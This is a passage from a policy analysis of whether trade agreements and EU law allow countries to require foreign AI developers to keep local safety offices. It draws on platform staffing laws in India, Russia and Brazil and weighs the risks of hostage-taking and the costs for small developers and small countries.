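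The ban covers only services supplied from abroad. If the American developer already sold through a Canadian subsidiary, Canada could regulate what that subsidiary must be able to do, although it could not require a particular legal form, such as a subsidiary instead of a branch. But the developer could close the subsidiary and sell from California, so a rule that applied only to existing offices would give developers a reason not to have one.

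Requiring local decision authority raises a separate problem. The investment rules of both agreements let a government require that most of a local company's directors be residents, but only if this does not materially impair the foreign owner's control. Giving a local safety officer the power to stop a release without the parent's consent is meant to limit that control. The rule may not apply directly, because it covers directors rather than safety officers, but a developer's home government could still argue that this power impairs the owner's control in a similar way.

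Both agreements let governments exempt existing laws, as well as whole sectors where they want to remain free to act. A new AI law would not be an existing law, so it would need a sector exemption broad enough to cover it. Financial services have their own chapter, which is one reason banks are an imperfect precedent. The Coalition of Services Industries, an American lobby group, notes that governments often make its members open local offices in finance and telecommunications (CSI (2026)).

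The agreements also contain a small substance test. A member may deny an agreement's benefits to a supplier owned by outsiders if the supplier has "no substantial business activities" in any other member country. If an American developer tried to get around its country's absence from the CPTPP by registering a nominal entity in Singapore and selling to Japan through it, Japan could refuse to treat the entity as a Singaporean supplier.

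The World Trade Organization's (WTO) services agreement, known as GATS, is looser. *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (WTO, 2013) explains that each member lists the service sectors it opens and can attach limits such as residency requirements. If a country has opened computer services to foreign suppliers without limits, requiring a local office might break that commitment. But most of these lists date from the 1990s, and it is unsettled which category a general-purpose AI model belongs in.

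### Could a safety exception save the rule?

A government that breaks one of these rules can still rely on an exception. For services, the USMCA incorporates three exceptions from GATS, which cover measures necessary to protect public morals or public order, to protect life or health, or to enforce laws, including safety laws, that are otherwise consistent with the agreement.

The hard part for the host country is proving that the measure is necessary. A trade panel weighs how much the measure contributes to its goal against how much it restricts trade, and asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Instead of a local office, the developer's home country would suggest a representative with real powers, remote access to test results, or a control that lets the regulator itself cut off local users. The host country could reply that representatives have had little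 power over the companies that appoint them. That seems a strong argument for requiring a local duty officer who must act at once, but a weak one for requiring evaluations to be run locally, since evaluators can work over a secure connection.

The government must also apply the rule equally to domestic and foreign companies. In 2005 the United States lost part of a WTO case that Antigua brought against its ban on online gambling. The appeal judges accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. An AI safety rule could fail in the same way if the government exempted a favored domestic company.

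National security is an easier justification. According to Global Affairs Canada, the USMCA lets a member take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. That wording leaves much of the judgment to the government. The GATS security exception is narrower and mainly covers military supplies, nuclear materials, war and international emergencies. A government could plausibly use the USMCA wording to justify the requirement for a model that helps people build biological weapons. It would be harder to do so in good faith for a homework helper, but a government that only wanted to protect its own AI industry could use the same discretion.

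A benefit version avoids most of these difficulties, because a developer without an office can still sell. The developer's home country might complain that local developers get the benefit automatically. But both agreements require equal treatment only "in like circumstances", and under the USMCA, legitimate public welfare objectives count in judging whether circumstances are alike. A lead regulator has good reason to distinguish a developer whose safety managers it can question from one whose managers are abroad.

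### Digital trade deals since 2025

New American trade deals add a different risk. By August 2026 the United States had concluded ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with Malaysia, Indonesia, Argentina, Taiwan and others. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), published by CCIA, an association of technology companies, reports that all ten forbid discrimination against American digital services or products. CCIA counts requiring companies to have a local presence as a barrier to digital trade, but the terms it quotes on that subject concern data storage and cloud certification, not offices.

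A substance test could still cause a dispute. IELP Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) points out that the agreements do not say whether "discriminate" refers to a measure's purpose or its effect. If Malaysia required a local safety team from every developer above a risk threshold, and the only three above it were American, the rule would be neutral on paper but apply only to American companies. Malaysia's agreement has a footnote affirming its right to regulate in the public interest, but most of the others do not.

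The agreements also bar governments from demanding proprietary technology or source code in return for market access, though regulators can still ask for them in specific investigations. A test that requires the developer to show unreleased results to its own local staff fits that rule better than one that requires it to routinely give them to the government.

The United States would largely judge compliance for itself. Under most of these deals, a government that believes the other has broken the terms should seek talks where feasible and may then act under its own law, for example by raising tariffs. The US Supreme Court has struck down the emergency tariffs named in some of the deals, as the IELP Blog notes, but the deals preserve other tariff powers. South Korea's commitment that American companies will not face "unnecessary barriers" in digital services is political and not binding.

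Other agreements are not yet settled. The EU and Canada finished negotiating a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026 but have not signed it. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) does not mention local offices, and Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) says Canada will keep its ability to regulate cybersecurity and national security. Switzerland is consulting until January 2027 on an e-commerce agreement among 67 WTO members (Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*). Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the four countries have questioned that agreement's status in the organisation. The USMCA's digital chapter may also change. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF,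 proposes using the agreement's annual reviews to lower barriers to AI. Such a change would make a market-entry test harder to defend.

### What one EU country can demand of another's companies

EU law is stricter about such requirements between member states. Freedom of establishment lets a company formed in one member state set up a branch or subsidiary in another. An American parent does not have this right, but its Irish subsidiary does.

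The leading case on substance concerned Cadbury Schweppes, a British chocolate and drinks company with two subsidiaries in Dublin that raised money and lent it to the rest of the group. Ireland taxed the subsidiaries' profits at 10 percent, so Britain tried to tax the parent on them, and claimed about £8.6 million for one subsidiary's 1996 profits. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2006) that Britain could do this only for "wholly artificial arrangements" intended to escape tax.

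Whether an arrangement is wholly artificial depends on facts that an outsider can check, chiefly whether the subsidiary has premises, staff and equipment and carries on genuine economic activity. The court gave "letter-box" and "front" companies as two examples of artificial arrangements, as Just Food's *UK* reports. The motive for choosing a country is not enough to make an arrangement artificial. The Lawyer's *ECJ ruling favours taxpayer* explains that a company may set up a subsidiary in a low-tax state because the tax is low. Britain also could not object that the Dublin subsidiaries' work could have been done equally well in Britain, and it had to give Cadbury Schweppes a chance to prove that the activity was real.

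The judgment therefore limits how much substance a member state can demand before accepting a subsidiary in another member state as genuine. A modest but real office is enough, which helps explain why groups placed a 28 percent larger share of their new subsidiaries in low-tax countries after the judgment. If a French developer moved its model-licensing business to Dublin with fifteen capable employees, France could not treat the Irish company as a sham just because the developer preferred the Irish regulator.

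France might still demand more for safety reasons. The court accepts restrictions that serve an important public interest, such as health, if they achieve their purpose and go no further than necessary. Cadbury Schweppes concerned the loss of tax revenue, so it does not settle what a state may do about a dangerous model. But France would have to justify requiring local decision-making authority separately, because an office can be genuine without having any.

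A compulsory local presence is harder still to justify. In 2022 the court ruled on a challenge by Airbnb's Irish company to an Italian law that made booking platforms without an Italian establishment appoint a tax representative in Italy. The court let Italy collect the platform's data and make it withhold tax, but found the representative requirement disproportionate. A member state that can't always demand a representative would need very good evidence to demand eleven safety staff.

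An EU-wide requirement would avoid most of this, because the developer could put the office in any member state. EU medicines law already works that way for the person responsible for drug safety.

### Why the haven has to agree

The registration version is the easiest to defend in court. A country decides which companies can exist under its law, so Cayman did not need anyone's permission to adopt its tax test. Even EU law lets a member state define the connection a company needs to be formed there and keep its status.

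It did need a reason, and the EU's blacklist and the OECD's reviews supplied one. Pressure on a country that hosted nominal AI companies would have to comply with trade law. The WTO's rule against favouring one member over another applies to every service sector, including those a country has not opened to foreign suppliers. Panama relied on this rule when it challenged Argentina's measures against countries that did not share tax information. A panel agreed, but the appeal judges overturned that finding in 2016 because the panel had not properly established that the suppliers it compared were alike.

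Argentina's success suggests that governments can defend such pressure if they tie it to a real difference between countries, such as whether regulators exchange information. A blacklist that included a competitor's territory but left out an equally lax ally would be harder to defend. Governments would also have to agree on what a haven must do to get off the list.

### What happened in India, Russia and Brazil

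In February 2021, India gave large social media platforms three months to comply with new rules. A platform with more than five million registered users had to employ a compliance officer, a contact person for the police and a complaints officer, all living in India. The compliance officer could face legal proceedings if the platform neglected its duties, and the platform could lose its legal protection for what users post. BuzzFeed News' *Big Tech Thought It Had A Billion Users In The Bag* places the rules within a government campaign against online criticism of its handling of the pandemic and the farmers' protests.

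Indian courts stopped Twitter from making a nominal appointment, and also stopped police from pursuing a local manager in place of the people who had the power. Two days before the deadline, police visited Twitter's offices after it had labelled posts by ruling-party politicians as manipulated. Twitter then filled the compliance post with a contractor, and a Delhi judge objected that the law required a real employee. By August the government accepted that Twitter had complied. Police in another state had also summoned the head of Twitter's Indian business over a video that users had shared. He argued that his company sold advertising and had no control over content, and a court in Karnataka threw out the summons.

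Russia passed its law in July 2021. From January 2022, it required foreign sites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open a local branch or company and register with the internet regulator, according to Global Voices' *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (2022). A site that refused could lose its advertising, its place in search results and finally its access to Russian users.

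Apple and Google had staff in Russia before the law took effect. In September 2021, on the day voting began, both removed an app by the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny's movement that told voters which candidate was most likely to beat the ruling party. The authorities had threatened to prosecute local employees, and agents had reportedly gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow. The law aimed to put more companies in the same position. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter anyway, and Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy when the authorities seized its bank account.

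Brazil's dispute with X began when a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered it to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and threatening democracy. X refused, calling the orders censorship. In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Moraes gave X a day to name a new one, then suspended the platform in Brazil, where it had more than 20 million users. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, upheld the suspension.

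The court also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that shared X's main owner, Elon Musk, and took money from it to cover X's fines. Within weeks, X blocked the user accounts, appointed a representative and paid fines of 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). Moraes let it return on 8 October.

### Enforcement or hostage-taking?

Brazil's experience with X supports the argument that a government needs someone to hold accountable. X could ignore court orders more easily once it had closed its office, and a court that cannot deliver an order or collect a fine can do little except block the service nationwide, which also harms users. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer refused to withdraw a dangerous model. A local officer who could switch off one feature might make it unnecessary to block the whole service.

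However, X complied because it had lost the market and had its money seized. The representative gave the court somewhere to send its orders, and the alleged threat of arrest only led X to close its office. That suggests a government with a large market can enforce its orders without threatening anybody personally.

Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, calls laws that require local staff "hostage-taking laws", because a government could detain employees whose company refuses its orders (Techdirt, *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*). Such laws can do harm even if arrests are rare. The Carnegie Endowment finds that intimidation of local staff helps determine how platforms moderate political content. *Beyond Safe Harbor*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, also warns of a chilling effect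 when employees carry the legal risk.

An AI developer's safety officer would be a more valuable hostage than a platform's sales manager, because the officer would see confidential results for unreleased models and could shut off service to the whole country. A government could demand those results for its security services, or order the officer to suspend a chatbot that answered questions about a disputed election. The officer's decision-making authority, which protects them from pressure by the parent company, would not protect them from these government demands.

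A government could also abuse the requirement for commercial reasons, by setting the required staffing just above what foreign developers can afford or by exempting a local competitor. CCIA lists local employee liability among the burdens that content laws place on foreign companies. It represents those companies, so it has an interest in calling regulation protectionist, but that criticism would be fair if a staffing rule had no connection to risk.

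### Safeguards that could separate the two

The most useful safeguard is to make the company liable before any individual. If a developer defies an order, the regulator should first fine it and then, if necessary, restrict the model. The safety officer should be penalized only for their own conduct, such as hiding a test result or ignoring an alarm, not for a decision that headquarters took over their objection. SFLC.in describes a similar general principle, under which employees are liable only if they were directly involved or knew about the harmful content. British bank managers can lose their money and careers for neglecting their duties, which seems to be enough personal risk for a safety officer too. Prison should be reserved for crimes such as deliberate fraud.

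An independent court should also review an order before anyone enforces it against a person, or soon afterwards in an emergency. WTO members already have to let service suppliers challenge administrative decisions that affect their trade. But PBS's *India internet law adds to fears over online speech, privacy* reported at least 13 legal challenges to the Indian rules and noted that such cases can last months or years.

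The law should also limit what the regulator can order. It could confine orders to listed dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and forbid orders about political opinions. Publishing every order, after a delay if secrecy is necessary, would make misuse easier to spot. A regulator separate from the police and from the authority that supervises online speech would have less reason to stretch its powers.

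Developers can use technical limits to reduce the risk of government abuse. They can give the local office a control that only suspends the model, which is much less useful to a censor than one that can change its answers. The office does not need access to the model's weights or customers' conversations to use this control, and without that access, its employees cannot be forced to hand them over. A government could still order a full suspension, but a country that wants one can usually block the service without the office's help.

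These legal safeguards would not have protected Google's staff in Moscow, because a government that controls its courts can ignore them. Where judges are not independent, a developer would do better to serve the country from abroad or not at all, and other governments should not press it to open an office there. A democracy that adopts a substance test also gives less democratic governments an example to cite. Germany required platforms to name a local contact for complaints about hate speech before many of the harsher laws appeared, and WILMap (2021) lists Brazil, Poland, India, Turkey, Vietnam and Pakistan among the countries that had or were considering such rules.

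### Small developers and small countries

A full local office is mostly a fixed cost. ModelCo, the developer in the earlier example, needed eleven safety staff to pass the test. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.65 million a year, however few customers ModelCo had there. If ten countries made the same demand, a developer would need 110 people, which is about 2 percent of a workforce of 5,000. A start-up with 80 employees would have to more than double in size.

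The simplest way to spare small developers is a threshold based on the number of users, which India and Russia both used. It would exempt most small AI developers, but also a tiny one with a very dangerous model. A better rule might exempt small developers from employing local staff but still require them to be reachable. They could give the regulator 24-hour access to a duty officer at headquarters and install the same local cut-off control that larger developers would need. Under the USMCA, members must "endeavor" to keep licensing procedures from burdening small businesses disproportionately, which supports such an exemption but does not require it.

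Small countries have the opposite problem, because developers can afford to leave them. Suppose 1 percent of the people in a country of 600,000 pay $20 a month for ModelCo's chatbot. The company earns $1.44 million a year there, less than the cost of its safety office. In a country of 60 million with the same share of subscribers, it earns $144 million, and the office costs a little over 1 percent of that. The smaller country would probably lose the service, or keep it only through foreign accounts that its regulator cannot supervise.

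Small countries are also more exposed to trade pressure. Bangladesh's agreement lets the United States reimpose tariffs if talks fail, and gives Bangladesh no equivalent right. Experts quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026) warn that even Indonesia, a country of more than 280 million people, has given up significant freedom to regulate digital platforms. Larger countries can face pressure too. The United States imposed sanctions on Moraes in July 2025, partly over his orders to online platforms, though it later lifted them.

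Sharing a neighbour's regional office would be cheaper, and the CPTPP allows it. A country may accept one member's authorisation of a service supplier without having to accept other members' authorisations, provided it gives them a fair chance to show that theirs are as good. New Zealand could therefore recognise a safety office that Australia had approved in Sydney, and give Singapore the chance to prove that its approvals meet the same standard. New Zealand would then depend on Australian officials to inspect the office.
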